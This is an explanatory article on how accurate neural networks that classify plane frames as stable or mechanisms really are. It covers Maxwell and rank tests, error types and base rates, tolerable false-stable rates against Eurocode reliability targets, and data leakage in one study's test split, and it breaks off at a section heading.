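# Test accuracy and fitness for use of neural networks that classify structural stability

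## Stable structures, mechanisms and the networks that classify them

Engineers have to know whether a structure keeps its shape before they ask how much load it can carry. Some arrangements of bars and joints fold like a lattice gate, because their joints can move without any bar changing length. Engineers call such a structure a mechanism, and they use the same word for the motion. Since the nineteenth century they have told stable structures from mechanisms by counting bars and by calculation. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks, which are computer models that learn a task from examples, to make the same distinction. A trained model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes is a classifier, and the classes here are "stable" and "unstable".

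Neural networks that classify structural stability often score close to 100% when their developers test them. Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Kinematic analysis of structural mechanics based on convolutional neural network*, trained one on drawings of small plane structures. It scored 100% on their test images and 93.7% on images of ten new structures. A structure wrongly classified as stable could collapse, so anyone relying on the classification needs to know which structures the score covers and how many errors the network could still make. Mechanics comes before statistics here because the test is reliable only if its cases are labelled correctly.

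### Bars, joints and two meanings of "stable"

A hinge lets the bars that meet at it turn relative to one another, while a rigid joint holds them at a fixed angle. The simplest model of a framework is the ideal truss, which uses only hinges. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Governing Equations for an Ideal Truss* defines it as a set of weightless bars with frictionless hinges at their ends and forces acting only at the joint centres. Each bar therefore carries only a pull or a push along its length.

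When the top of a hinged square is pushed sideways, the square leans into a rhombus while all four bars keep their lengths. A hinged triangle cannot do this, because three side lengths fix the three angles. Making one corner of the square rigid also stops it from moving, because the two bars at that corner become a single L-shaped piece, which forms a triangle of three pieces and three hinges with the other two bars. Zhang and colleagues draw each hinge as a red circle and treat bars that meet without a circle as rigidly connected, so adding one small circle to a picture can turn a stable structure into an unstable one.

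Stability here means kinematic stability, which concerns whether the structure can move freely. Zhang and colleagues call a system geometrically stable if it keeps its shape under arbitrary loads, and geometrically unstable if it loses its shape under a very small load. They ignore the supports, the foundation and any stretching of the material.

Engineers also use the word "stability" in a different sense, when they discuss buckling. LibreTexts' *Structural stability of discrete conservative systems* describes buckling as a loss of stiffness, or of stable equilibrium, that occurs when a rising load reaches a critical value. Its first model is an upright rigid rod of length L that carries a weight P on top and stands on a hinged base, where a spring of stiffness K resists rotation. The upright position is stable while P is below K/L and unstable above it. Without the spring, K and the critical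 load are both zero, so the rod is a mechanism and falls over under any weight. A mechanism therefore differs from a structure that buckles in having no stiffness against its free motion even before it is loaded.

A slender column can be kinematically stable and still buckle under the roof it carries. A classifier of kinematic stability would be correct to label this column "stable", so a correct label does not show that a structure can carry its load.

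### Counting bars

A joint in a plane can move in two independent directions, horizontally and vertically, so j unconnected joints have 2j independent movements. Each bar removes at most one of them, because it fixes one distance. A free-standing frame always keeps three: it can slide sideways, slide up or down, and rotate as a whole. A frame with b bars that uses every bar to good effect and has no other freedom left must therefore satisfy

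b = 2j − 3.

James Clerk Maxwell published the rule in 1864. *Phonons and elasticity in critically coordinated lattices* (Lubensky, Kane and colleagues, 2015), a review of the physics of such frames, illustrates it with the Warren truss, a row of equilateral triangles patented in 1848. The truss in the review has 9 joints and 15 bars, which fits the rule because 2 × 9 − 3 = 15.

For a frame on supports, engineers count the support reactions together with the bars, and the condition becomes m + r = 2j, with m bars and r reactions. (In what follows m stands for something else, the number of mechanisms.)

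The hinged square has 4 joints, so it needs 5 bars to be stable. It has only 4, and it has one mechanism. Adding a diagonal gives it 5 bars, which form two triangles with a common side, and the frame is stable.

Adding a second square that shares a vertical bar with the first gives a frame with 6 joints and, without diagonals, 7 bars. Maxwell's rule requires 9, so the frame needs two diagonals. With one in each square, the frame is stable. With both in the left square, the frame still has 9 bars and satisfies the rule, but the right square can lean over. Lubensky and colleagues use this pair of frames to show where the rule fails.

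The left square needed only one diagonal, so the other is redundant. It does have an effect, though. Shorten one of the crossed diagonals slightly with a turnbuckle and the whole square tightens up: both diagonals go into tension and the four sides into compression, with the forces balanced at every joint and no outside load. Engineers call such a set of internal forces a state of self-stress. In 1978 C. R. Calladine built it into the count. In the plane, as Connelly, Fowler and colleagues (2008), in *When is a symmetric pin-jointed framework isostatic?*, write it,

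m − s = 2j − b − 3,

where m is the number of mechanisms and s the number of states of self-stress. For 6 joints and 9 bars the right-hand side is zero. That holds for the frame with one diagonal in each square, where m and s are both 0, and it holds just as well for the frame with both diagonals on the left, where m and s are both 1. Counting bars gives the difference between two numbers when the engineer needs one of them.

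Counting the bars in parts of the frame can catch this example. The left square on its own has 4 joints and 6 bars, one more than 2 × 4 − 3, so one bar there must be redundant. Gerard Laman developed this kind of check into a sufficient criterion for plane frames in 1970, though Connelly and colleagues note well-known problems in extending it to three dimensions. Inspection by eye is not a dependable substitute. The online textbook chapter *Forces in Statically Determinate Trusses* describes a compound truss (simple trusses joined by linking members) with 16 bars, 4 reactions and 10 joints. The count is exactly right, since 16 + 4 = 2 × 10, but the chapter warns that it can still be quite difficult to see whether such a truss is stable.

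### The rank test

An exact method uses the positions of the joints. When two joints move by small amounts, the bar between them changes length by the difference of their movements, measured along the bar. Writing this as an equation for every bar gives a matrix with one row per bar and two columns per joint, which converts any set of joint movements into bar extensions. A mechanism is a set of movements that the matrix converts into zero extension in every bar, apart from the three movements of the frame as a whole.

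For the two squares, number the lower joints 1, 2, 3 from left to right and the upper joints 4, 5, 6, and write u for a joint's horizontal movement and v for its vertical movement. With both diagonals in the left square, the nine extensions are:

| Bar | Extension |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | u2 − u1 |
| 2–3 | u3 − u2 |
| 4–5 | u5 − u4 |
| 5–6 | u6 − u5 |
| 1–4 | v4 − v1 |
| 2–5 | v5 − v2 |
| 3–6 | v6 − v3 |
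| 1–5 (diagonal) | (u5 − u1 + v5 − v1) / √2 |
| 2–4 (diagonal) | (u2 − u4 + v4 − v2) / √2 |

The sum of the two diagonal rows, multiplied by √2, equals the sum of the rows for 1–2, 4–5, 1–4 and 2–5, the four sides of the left square. One of the nine rows is therefore redundant. Without the row for 2–4, no such relation remains among the other eight, so the matrix has rank 8, the number of its independent rows.

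Everything else follows by subtraction. There are 12 possible movements and 8 independent conditions on them, which leaves 4 free movements. Three belong to the frame as a whole, so there is one mechanism. There are 9 bars and 8 independent rows, so there is one state of self-stress. In general, for a plane frame whose matrix has rank r,

m = 2j − 3 − r and s = b − r.

The mechanism raises joints 3 and 6 by the same small amount while the other four stay put. Only v3 and v6 change, and they appear in the table only in the row for bar 3–6, where they cancel. Moving the diagonal 2–4 into the right square turns it into bar 2–6, with extension (u6 − u2 + v6 − v2) / √2. The same motion would stretch this bar. The rank rises to 9, and no mechanism remains.

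One rank gives both answers because the same matrix, with its rows and columns swapped, converts bar forces into the loads they balance at the joints. A redundant row in the original matrix therefore corresponds to a set of bar forces that balance each other without any load.

One of the method's assumptions is that the equations are linear, which means they hold for very small movements. MIT OpenCourseWare's chapter derives the full relation, which has a further term that depends on the square of the movement and represents the bar's change of direction. This term matters in a flattened triangle, where three hinges lie on a straight line, with a 1-metre bar from each outer hinge to the middle one and a 2-metre bar between the outer two. The count is right, with 3 joints and 3 bars, but the rank is 2, and the calculation gives one mechanism, in which the middle hinge moves at right angles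 to the line. A movement of 1 centimetre would stretch each short bar by only 0.05 millimetres, and the linear equations omit this stretch. Engineers call such a motion an infinitesimal mechanism. The hinged square has a finite mechanism, which keeps moving for as long as it is pushed. Lubensky and colleagues point out that the rank alone does not distinguish the two.

The version above also covers only movement in one plane, and Connelly and colleagues note that a frame with no freedom in its plane may still have mechanisms out of it. In three dimensions each joint has three movements and the frame as a whole has six, so the equations need extra columns. Rigid joints need additional terms for rotation. The result applies only to the joints and bars entered, so if the list includes a bar that the builder left out, even an exact calculation gives the wrong answer.

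### How a network learns to classify structures

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The drawing classifier of Zhang and colleagues has 8,757 of them, which is very few by current standards. The formula converts an input into a number between 0 and 1, which the developers treat as the probability that the structure belongs to the class they have labelled 1. At first the parameters are random, and so are the answers. Training corrects them using a loss function, which measures how far the outputs are from the true labels. Zhang and colleagues chose a loss function that is standard for two classes. If the true label is 1 and the output is p, the loss is ln(1/p). An output of 0.97 gives a loss of 0.03, while a confident mistake such as 0.02 gives a loss of 3.9. The training program calculates the loss on a batch of examples, shifts every parameter slightly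 in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000. Nobody programs in the bar count or the rank test, so the network learns only from pictures and labels.

The form of the input limits what a network can detect. Zhang and colleagues used colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. Their model is a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters, here three pixels by three, across a picture. Early filters respond to local features such as a patch of colour. Between rounds of filtering, the network halves the picture's width and height, so later filters cover more of the structure. After six rounds, a grid of 4 by 4 remains. In the trained model, one filter in the first layer responded most strongly to red patches, which are the hinges in these drawings. The researchers also mapped which regions of one test image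 contributed most to the answer "unstable". The map highlighted a hinged quadrilateral, which is encouraging, but it covers only one image.

In *Machine Learning of Implicit Combinatorial Rules in Mechanical Metamaterials*, van Mastrigt, Dijkstra and colleagues (2022) used more abstract images to classify metamaterials, which are materials whose behaviour comes from the pattern of small repeated units. They turned each pattern of building blocks into a pixel image and trained networks to recognise the patterns with particular free motions.

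The other common input is a graph, which lists the joints as nodes and the bars as edges. *Predicting rigidity and connectivity percolation in disordered particulate networks using graph neural networks* (Head, 2025) describes graph neural networks trained to separate rigid spring networks from non-rigid ones. Every node starts with the value 1. In each layer the model combines a node's value with those of its neighbours, so after a few layers the value reflects the pattern of connections around the node. A last step merges all the node values into one answer. An edge could carry the length or stiffness of its bar, but Head supplied only the connections, expecting rigidity to depend mainly on them.

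For most networks, the connections alone determine stability. The flattened triangle is an exception because it has the same graph as an ordinary triangle, so no model that receives only the connections can tell the two apart. Head reduced the problem by randomly shifting the nodes of each lattice before calculating the labels, because springs in a straight line can cause misleading results. That is sensible for a study of random materials, but bridges and roofs contain many straight lines.

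Developers divide their labelled examples into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training set only. During training they check progress on a validation set, and they use the results to choose between versions of the model and decide when to stop. Head's program stopped training if the validation loss rose more than 10% above its lowest value, a sign that the model had begun to memorise its training examples, or if the loss failed to improve for 50 epochs. Developers use the test set only at the end, to produce the published score. The validation score tends to overstate accuracy because it has influenced the choice of model. Head divided the data 4:1:1 between training, validation and test, and Zhang and colleagues used half for training and a quarter for each of the others.

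Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on data that the developers set aside from their own dataset before training. It estimates how accurate the network will be on further cases of the kind the dataset contains. It does not establish whether a bridge designer's next drawing is such a case.

### Two kinds of error

A stability classifier can make two kinds of error. The dangerous kind is a false-stable error, in which it labels an unstable structure "stable". In a false alarm, it labels a stable structure "unstable", and somebody then spends time checking the structure or pays for a bar it did not need. Accuracy counts both kinds together, so developers use a confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted ones, to show them separately.

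van Mastrigt and colleagues published such tables for their metamaterials. In one task the network had to recognise designs with additional free motions beyond the one that every design has. Strictly speaking none of these designs is stable, but a missed motion is the natural counterpart of a false-stable error. On the test set the results were:

| | Network: additional motions | Network: none |
|---|---|---|
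| Additional motions exist | 43,418 | 750 |
| None exist | 453 | 105,361 |

The accuracy is 99.2%, but the network missed 1.7% of the designs that have additional motions. That miss rate is about twice the overall error rate and four times the false-alarm rate.

Accuracy is even less informative when one class is rare. In another of their tasks, only 686 of 149,980 test designs had the motions being sought. The network did very well, missing one of the 686 designs and raising 29 false alarms. But a program that classified every design as lacking these motions would have missed all of them and still scored 99.5%.

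The balance between the two kinds of error can also vary with the data. Head found roughly equal numbers of each in most of the tests, but for the smallest simulated gels, with 100 particles, the model more often called rigid networks non-rigid than the reverse. For a builder, that is the safer error. Developers can partly control the balance by choosing the output value that separates "stable" from "unstable". A stricter cut-off for "stable" reduces false-stable errors but increases false alarms.

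### Why train a network for a question with an exact answer

There is hardly any reason to train a network to classify a single truss with known dimensions. A plane frame with 100 joints gives a matrix with 200 columns, and a laptop finds its rank in a fraction of a second. Zhang and colleagues hope that networks will one day surpass human experts on complex structures, but they also observe that experts analyze such structures by computer rather than judge them by eye. Given the same joints and bars, a network can at best equal that analysis, so the reason to train one has to be speed or the ability to use inputs that the calculation cannot take.

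Speed matters when there are very many designs to examine. In the metamaterial work, the time for the exact calculation grows nearly with the cube of the number of building blocks in the repeating unit, while the network's time grows in proportion to that number. But the training labels come from the exact calculation, which must be run first. The test set of about 150,000 designs was 15% of the data, which implies that roughly a million designs were calculated. A network like this saves time overall only if its users go on to screen far more designs than they needed to train it.

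*Prospecting for Pluripotency in Metamaterial Design* (van Mastrigt, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for patterns of 5 by 5 blocks with unusually many free motions. Each block can point in four directions, so there are 4^25 patterns, or about 10^15. The researchers trained a network to estimate the number of motions, which it did two orders of magnitude faster than the exact count. They then ran a genetic algorithm, a search program that repeatedly alters and recombines its best candidates, using the network's estimates to choose which candidates to keep. Within minutes on a desktop computer, the search found designs of a type that makes up about one in 100 million of all patterns. The network tended to overestimate the number of motions in these extreme designs, which lay beyond anything in its training data, but a significant fraction of the designs found were truly of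 this rare type. Such errors are acceptable in a design search because a wrong estimate only wastes a candidate, and the designer can run the exact calculation on the few that remain before anyone relies on them.

The other reason to use a network is that it can work from a drawing. The rank test needs coordinates, a list of bars and the type of every joint, and a scanned plan or paper sketch doesn't supply these in a form that a program can use directly. With a network that accepts the picture, nobody has to type them in. General-purpose language models can now read such drawings as well. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen of these models 200 plane truss problems, each with a written statement and a diagram. The models solved between 64.5% and 97.0% of the problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest. Most of the problems asked for the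 forces in particular bars. Apostolakis and colleagues included only trusses they had confirmed were stable, so the results don't show whether the models can identify a mechanism.

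## Setting the decision and the errors it can tolerate

An error rate that is harmless in a search for new metamaterials would be dangerous in an office that approved scaffolding based only on a classifier's answer. Fitness for use therefore depends on the job. It requires enough evidence that the classifier, in its defined role and with its checks, keeps risk within the agreed limit. A test score is part of that evidence, but the people who will use the answer have to set the role, the checks and the limit.

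McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, illustrate the point with a humanoid robot. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, and the best precaution may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they begin work. Some standards allow engineers to assess a component without reference to any one use, but McDermid and colleagues find this difficult in practice because the engineers must then analyse every possible use. A developer who declared a stability classifier safe in general would have to do the same.

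### Four roles for one classifier

The table compares four jobs that a stability classifier could plausibly do.

| Role | Who acts on the answer | Result of a false-stable error | Result of a false alarm | What could catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching aid | A student | A wrong idea of what keeps a frame rigid | Also a wrong idea | The lecturer or a worked solution |
| Filter in early design search | A program that drops "unstable" designs | A wasted exact calculation | Loss of a usable design | Exact calculation catches false-stable errors; nothing catches false alarms |
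| Second check on an engineer's work | The engineer | A mechanism stays in the design if the engineer missed it too | Time spent rechecking | A later reviewer, if there is one |
| Sole check before approval | The person who signs the approval | Builders start to erect a mechanism | A delay, or an unnecessary bar | Perhaps the site crew, when the frame sways |

In teaching, both errors do about equal harm, so overall accuracy is a fair summary. In a design search, a false alarm is more serious because the program discards a stable design and nobody looks at it again, whereas the exact calculation identifies any mechanism that the network wrongly classifies as stable. The search should use a lenient cut-off for "stable" and the approval office a strict one, even if both run the same network.

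The US Food and Drug Administration has draft guidance on AI models that support decisions about drugs. According to a summary by DiMe Society, a digital medicine association, the guidance bases a model's risk on how much its evidence counts relative to other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be. By the same measure, a structural classifier used as a search filter has great influence on a decision of little consequence. A classifier used as a second check has less influence, but a wrong decision could kill someone. One used as the sole check rates high on both influence and consequence.

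The classifier's role can also change without anyone deciding that it should. An engineer whose analyses have matched the classifier's answers a few hundred times may stop analyzing routine frames. The classifier is then the only check on those frames, even if the office still calls it a second check.

### The operating domain

The operating domain is the stated range of structures, drawings and uses that the developers intend the classifier for. A useful statement of the domain is specific enough that someone can check whether a drawing falls within it before submitting the drawing.

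Setting the decision starts with the type of structure. Zhang and colleagues trained their network on plane structures made of bars, which excludes space frames, plates and cables. A cable resists only pulling, so a cable used as the diagonal of a hinged square stops the square from leaning one way but goes slack when it leans the other way. A picture that shows the cable as an ordinary line doesn't show this difference.

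The structure's size needs an upper limit in joints or bars. For a network that takes images as input, it also needs a limit in pixels, because a truss with 40 panels drawn across an image 256 pixels wide has about six pixels per panel, which is hardly enough to show a hinge as a circle.

Supports can change whether a structure is stable. Zhang and colleagues leave them out, so their label "stable" refers to a free-standing structure. By that definition, two bars joined by a hinge are a mechanism. Pinning their outer ends to the ground makes them a three-hinged arch, which is stable as long as the three hinges do not lie on one line. (The arch has 3 joints, 2 bars and 4 reactions, and 2 + 4 = 2 × 3.) Conversely, a triangle that is stable when free-standing swings like a pendulum when hung from a single pin. A network that classified every free-standing frame correctly would still mislead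 a user who wanted to know about the arch or the hanging triangle.

The statement must also list the joint types. Real connections include sliding joints and bolted plates that only partly resist rotation, and a network limited to hinges and rigid joints has no category for them. Developers should also specify how they label infinitesimal mechanisms such as the flattened triangle, because a user may reasonably expect either label.

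The correct label for a drawing can depend on whether crossing bars are connected, a convention that is easy to overlook. In the pictures of Zhang and colleagues, two bars that cross are rigidly connected at the crossing. On many engineering drawings, crossing diagonals pass each other without being connected. For example, a square frame might have hinges at its four corners, two upright sides, two crossing diagonals, and no top or bottom bar. If the diagonals pass each other, the frame has 4 bars where it needs 5, so it is a mechanism. If they are rigidly connected, they form a single X-shaped piece that fixes the distances between all four corners, so the frame is stable.

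The statement should also include the conditions of use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) divides the records of a self-driving car's safety monitor into "operational slices". Each slice covers one combination of road type, light, weather, speed band and software version. For a stability classifier, comparable conditions would be the program that produced the drawing, whether the drawing was scanned from paper, and the version of the trained model.

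A network with two classes cannot enforce any of these limits, because it assigns one of the two classes to every image, whether the image shows a plane frame, a space frame or no structure at all. A person or another program has to reject unsuitable drawings.

### What a 6.3% error rate does to 1,000 designs

Suppose that an office submits 1,000 designs a year, that 20 of them are unstable, and that the classifier is wrong about 6.3% of the designs in each class. The figure is the overall error rate of Zhang and colleagues' network on images of new structures. The expected results are:

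- Of the 20 unstable designs, the classifier detects 18.7 and passes 1.3 as stable.
- Of the 980 stable designs, it passes 918 and flags 62.
- It raises about 80 alarms, of which 18.7, or 23%, are true.

An engineer who follows up the alarms will find nothing wrong in three cases out of four. This is a consequence of the base rate, the share of unstable designs among those submitted. Stable designs outnumber unstable ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the mechanisms do. If p is the base rate, e the false-stable rate (the share of unstable designs that the classifier calls stable) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of stable designs that it calls unstable), then

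share of alarms that are true = p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)f].

With both error rates at 6.3%, an alarm is about 15 times (0.937/0.063) as likely for an unstable design as for a stable one. An alarm therefore raises the odds of a mechanism from 1:49 to about 15:49, or a probability of 23%. An answer of "stable" divides the odds by the same factor, so about one such answer in 730 is wrong. The classifier gives about 920 of these answers a year, so on average slightly more than one a year is wrong.

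Zhang and colleagues tested equal numbers of images of stable and unstable structures. The table shows the results of the same error rates at that 50% base rate and at a much lower one.

| Unstable designs per 1,000 | 2 | 20 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms passed as stable | 0.13 | 1.3 | 31.5 |
| Stable designs flagged | 63 | 62 | 31.5 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 3% | 23% | 94% |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
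| Accuracy of always answering "stable" | 99.8% | 98% | 50% |

If engineers had already found and corrected 18 of the 20 mechanisms, a classifier used as a second check would face a base rate of 2 in 1,000. The designs would be safer, but each alarm would be less likely to be true. Only about two of 65 alarms would be true, and an engineer who has dismissed thirty false ones in a row may well dismiss the next one too.

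High accuracy can be worthless here, as with the rare metamaterial designs. A program that labels every design "stable" scores 98% on the office's designs, more than the network does, but passes all 20 mechanisms as stable. Esteghamati, Bean and colleagues (2024) warn structural engineers in *Beyond development* that when one class greatly outnumbers the other, an accurate classifier is often better at recognising the larger class. In structural work, that class is usually the structures that did not fail.

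Zhang and colleagues report only the total error, so applying 6.3% to each class is an assumption. With equal numbers of stable and unstable images, a total error of 6.3% is compatible with any false-stable rate from 0 to 12.6%. At a rate of 12.6%, the network would pass about 2.5 of the office's 20 mechanisms as stable and raise no false alarms. At a rate of 0, it would pass none of them but flag about 123 stable designs as unstable.

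### Deriving a tolerable false-stable rate

An office can work backwards from the harm it is prepared to risk. Let N be the number of designs that reach the classifier in a year, p the share of them that are unstable, e the false-stable rate, and k the chance that all later checks miss a mechanism that the classifier has passed. The expected number of mechanisms that reach the building site each year is N × p × e × k. If the office can accept at most T of them a year, then

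e ≤ T / (N × p × k).

T depends on how much harm an error causes. If the office sets a limit on the expected harm per year, counted in deaths or in money, T is that limit divided by the average harm from one mechanism on site. An office that designs garden pergolas can accept a larger T than one that designs grandstands.

This example uses T = 0.01, which means one mechanism on site per century. In practice the office and its regulator would have to agree on the number.

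If the classifier is the only check, 20 mechanisms a year reach it and no later check can catch its errors, so k is 1. The tolerable false-stable rate is then 0.01/20, or 0.05%. At a false-stable rate of 6.3%, the office would send an average of 1.3 mechanisms to site each year.

When used as a second check, the classifier receives the 2 mechanisms a year that the engineers have missed. With no further review, the tolerable rate is 0.01/2, or 0.5%. At a rate of 6.3%, one mechanism would reach a site about every eight years. The result is the same if the engineers' check comes after the classifier, with 20 mechanisms and k = 0.1. The office must count that check only once, because including it in both p and k would make the arrangement look ten times safer than it is.

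In a design search, an exact calculation follows the network's classification. Suppose that this calculation misses one mechanism in 1,000 (k = 0.001) because somebody has entered a bar that is not in the design. With 20 mechanisms, the tolerable error rate for the network is 50%, so a rate of 6.3% is well within the limit. A search may screen millions of candidates, but N should include only those that a designer might take forward. The number of good designs that the network rejects limits its usefulness as a filter.

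The second-check calculation assumes, often wrongly, that the classifier finds the mechanisms engineers miss as easily as it finds any others. A faint hinge mark on a poor scan could mislead both. Safety engineers call this a common cause failure, and McDermid and colleagues describe the search for such causes as a particular concern in complex systems. If the classifier misses half of the mechanisms that have already escaped the engineers, one a year reaches a site instead of one every eight years, even though its average false-stable rate is still 6.3%. A second check should therefore be judged by its false-stable rate on mechanisms that competent engineers have overlooked, which a test set of obvious mechanisms does not measure.

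False alarms also need a limit, based on staff time. If the office has time to recheck 20 of its 980 stable designs a year, the tolerable false-alarm rate is 20/980, or about 2%. A stricter cut-off for "stable" misses fewer unstable designs but raises more false alarms, so a given network may have no cut-off that meets both limits. The office then has to improve the network, add a check or give the network a less demanding role.

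Records of the classifier's mistakes should distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad compared the conclusions a cautious assessor can draw from failure logs with and without this distinction. They found that logs without it can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

### Target failure probabilities in structural codes

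Structural engineers already have numerical limits on failure, and someone setting T, or even e, may be tempted to borrow one. In Europe these limits are in EN 1990, which sets out the basis of design for the Eurocodes, the common European rules for buildings and civil engineering works. The catalogue entry *EN 1990-1:2023+A1:2026* (2026) from AENOR, a Spanish certification company that also distributes standards, gives 18 March 2026 as the date of the current edition of the part on new structures. Countries are still changing over. In the United Kingdom, the first generation of Eurocodes remains applicable until 30 March 2028 unless an authority specifies otherwise, according to BSI, the national standards body.

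EN 1990 expresses reliability as an index, β, which corresponds to a failure probability of Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the margin between a member's strength and its load were normally distributed, β would be the number of standard deviations by which the average margin exceeds zero. The target β depends on the consequence class, which grades how much harm a failure would do. The table gives the targets from the 2023 text, as reproduced in a guideline for geotechnical engineers by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2024), and the failure probabilities calculated from them.

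| Consequence class | Expected loss of life or injury | β, 1 year | β, 50 years | Probability of failure in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Low | 4.2 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
| CC2 | Medium | 4.7 | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| CC3 | High | 5.2 | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 |

National authorities may set other values. Few designers calculate β. *Target reliabilities in codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder) explains that code writers roughly assess the consequences of each type of failure, choose a minimum reliability, and translate it into partial factors, which are safety margins on loads and strengths. *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’* (Formichi, 2025) cites the usual load factors, 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.50 for variable ones, and the finding that designs using them meet the target β of 3.8 on average.

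These targets concern uncertain loads and strengths. Designing a mechanism for 1.35 times its own weight, or making its bars thicker, does not stop it moving. Its presence in an approved design is a gross error, and Formichi quotes the note in EN 1990 that excludes such errors: "This document does not make allowance for gross human errors." The standard relies on other measures to prevent them. The extract in iTeh's *EN 1990:2023* (2023) lists among its assumptions that qualified and experienced people make the design and that they work under adequate control and supervision. JCSS's *Target Reliability*, a chapter of the model code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, likewise makes its targets conditional on quality assurance intended to avoid gross errors. A stability classifier would be part of that quality assurance. Using the target as the classifier's permitted error rate would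 therefore be circular, because the target holds only if such checks work.

The excluded errors account for a sizeable share of failures. *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* compares three Dutch sources on structural failures: a confidential reporting system, arbitration awards and reports in a building newspaper. On average, about 35% of the failures originated in the design phase. Ren et al. (2024) observe that aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have gone further than construction in treating human error as a problem of the whole system.

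The CC2 target and the false-stable rate also have different denominators. The target limits the share of all structures that fail over 50 years of service, or more exactly the share of individual members and failure modes, since JRC points out that engineers mostly apply the targets at that level. A false-stable rate is a share of the unstable designs alone. Suppose an office nevertheless decided that mechanisms may reach the site in no more than 1 in 14,000 designs. In the example above, that would allow a false-stable rate of 0.36% for the sole check and 3.6% for the second check, and would place no limit on the search filter. The limits differ because the base rate and the later checks differ. Even these limits would be too generous, since they would let a single type of blunder cause as many failures as the code allows for all the uncertainty in a member's load and strength.

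The target is a convention for calibrating design rules, not a measured frequency of collapse. It therefore differs from a classifier's errors, which an office can count directly. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated β for 810 typical design situations. The weighted average was between 3.48 and 3.74, depending on which of three permitted load formulas the designer uses. With the formula that came closest to the target, individual situations ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which corresponds to failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 300,000. The researchers add that nobody has reported higher failure rates in the countries that use the less demanding formulas. JRC attributes part of the gap between calculated and observed failures to "hidden safety", such as designers assuming a hinge where the real joint is partly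 fixed. JCSS recommends an annual failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 for the most common design situation, roughly ten times what EN 1990 allows for CC2.

The consequence classes are still useful for setting T. EN 1990 reduces the permitted probability by a factor of about seven or eight for each higher class, and an office could reduce T in similar steps. If T = 0.01 is right for 1,000 ordinary buildings in CC2, the same number of structures in CC3 would need a T of about 0.0012. If the classifier were the only check, its false-stable rate could then be at most 0.006%, and demonstrating this would take tens of thousands of unstable test cases. Adding an independent check that misses one mechanism in 100 would raise the tolerable rate to 0.6%. EN 1990 has no target for CC4, the highest class, and the JRC recommends a separate risk analysis for such structures.

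## Splitting the data so that the test contains new structures

The tolerable error rates above apply to designs that an office has yet to draw, so a developer has to test the network on structures that are also new to it. Many published tests fail to meet this condition because of leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training and inflates its score. The drawing classifier of Zhang and colleagues is a clear example because they tested it both with and without leakage.

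### Twenty-four structures in 17,496 images

Zhang and colleagues drew 12 stable and 12 unstable structures in an animation program. They rendered each structure from nine camera distances, rotated each image to nine angles 40 degrees apart, and then applied nine combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 10 pixels. This gave 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 images of each structure, or 17,496 in all. They then shuffled the images and used half for training and a quarter each for validation and testing. Their network scored 100% on all three parts.

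Shuffling left each structure with about 364 images in the training set and 182 in the test set. For every image, eight others show the same structure at the same size and angle and differ only in their shift. The chance that none of the eight landed in the training set, which held half the images, is about (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256. More than 99% of the test images therefore differed from some training image only by a shift of at most 20 pixels in each direction.

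A program could score 100% on this test without using any mechanics, by recognising which of the 24 structures a picture shows and recalling its label. The network may have learned more than that, but it would get the same score either way. Zhang and colleagues noted that the model had seen all the test structures during training, with only their scale, rotation and position changed, and concluded that its ability to generalise needed a further test.

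### The ten new structures

For that test they drew ten completely different structures, five stable and five unstable, and varied them in the same way to make 7,290 images. The network classified 93.7% of them correctly and got about 459 wrong.

Scaling, turning or shifting a drawing does not change whether the structure is stable. If the network had given the same answer for all 729 images of each structure, its accuracy would have been a multiple of 10%. It was not, so the network must have classified at least one structure as both stable and unstable, depending on how the drawing was scaled, turned or shifted. Zhang and colleagues do not report how the 459 errors were distributed among the structures. All of them could belong to one structure that the network misclassified in 63% of its images, or each of the ten could account for about 46. With only ten independent structures, the error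 rate is also much less certain than it would be with 7,290 independent images.

The researchers repeated both tests with VGG16, a much larger network that other developers had trained on 1.4 million labelled images of animals, buildings and other subjects. They first froze its filters and trained only a new final classifier on the structural drawings. Then they fine-tuned the network by also retraining its last two filtering layers.

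| Network | Training, validation and original test sets | Ten new structures |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 100% | 93.7% |
| VGG16, frozen | 100% | 67.3% |
| VGG16, fine-tuned | 100% | 89.2% |

On new structures, the frozen network made five times as many errors as the small one, and its accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The original test did not reveal this, so a developer who had only that test might have picked the frozen network, perhaps because VGG16 is better known.

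If developers use the new structures to choose between three networks, those structures serve as a validation set, and the chosen network's score on them will be slightly too high. Estimating its accuracy without this bias would require another batch of new structures.

Zhang and colleagues note that 93.7% is below the accuracy of human experts, which they assume to be 100% on such simple structures. They did not test any engineers, and their study does not cover complex structures. They attribute the shortfall to having only 24 structures to learn from and propose generating many more automatically. This is practical because the rank test can label a small random frame almost instantly. A set of 17,496 different frames with one picture each would be no larger than theirs and would contain 729 times as many structures.

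### What each split estimates

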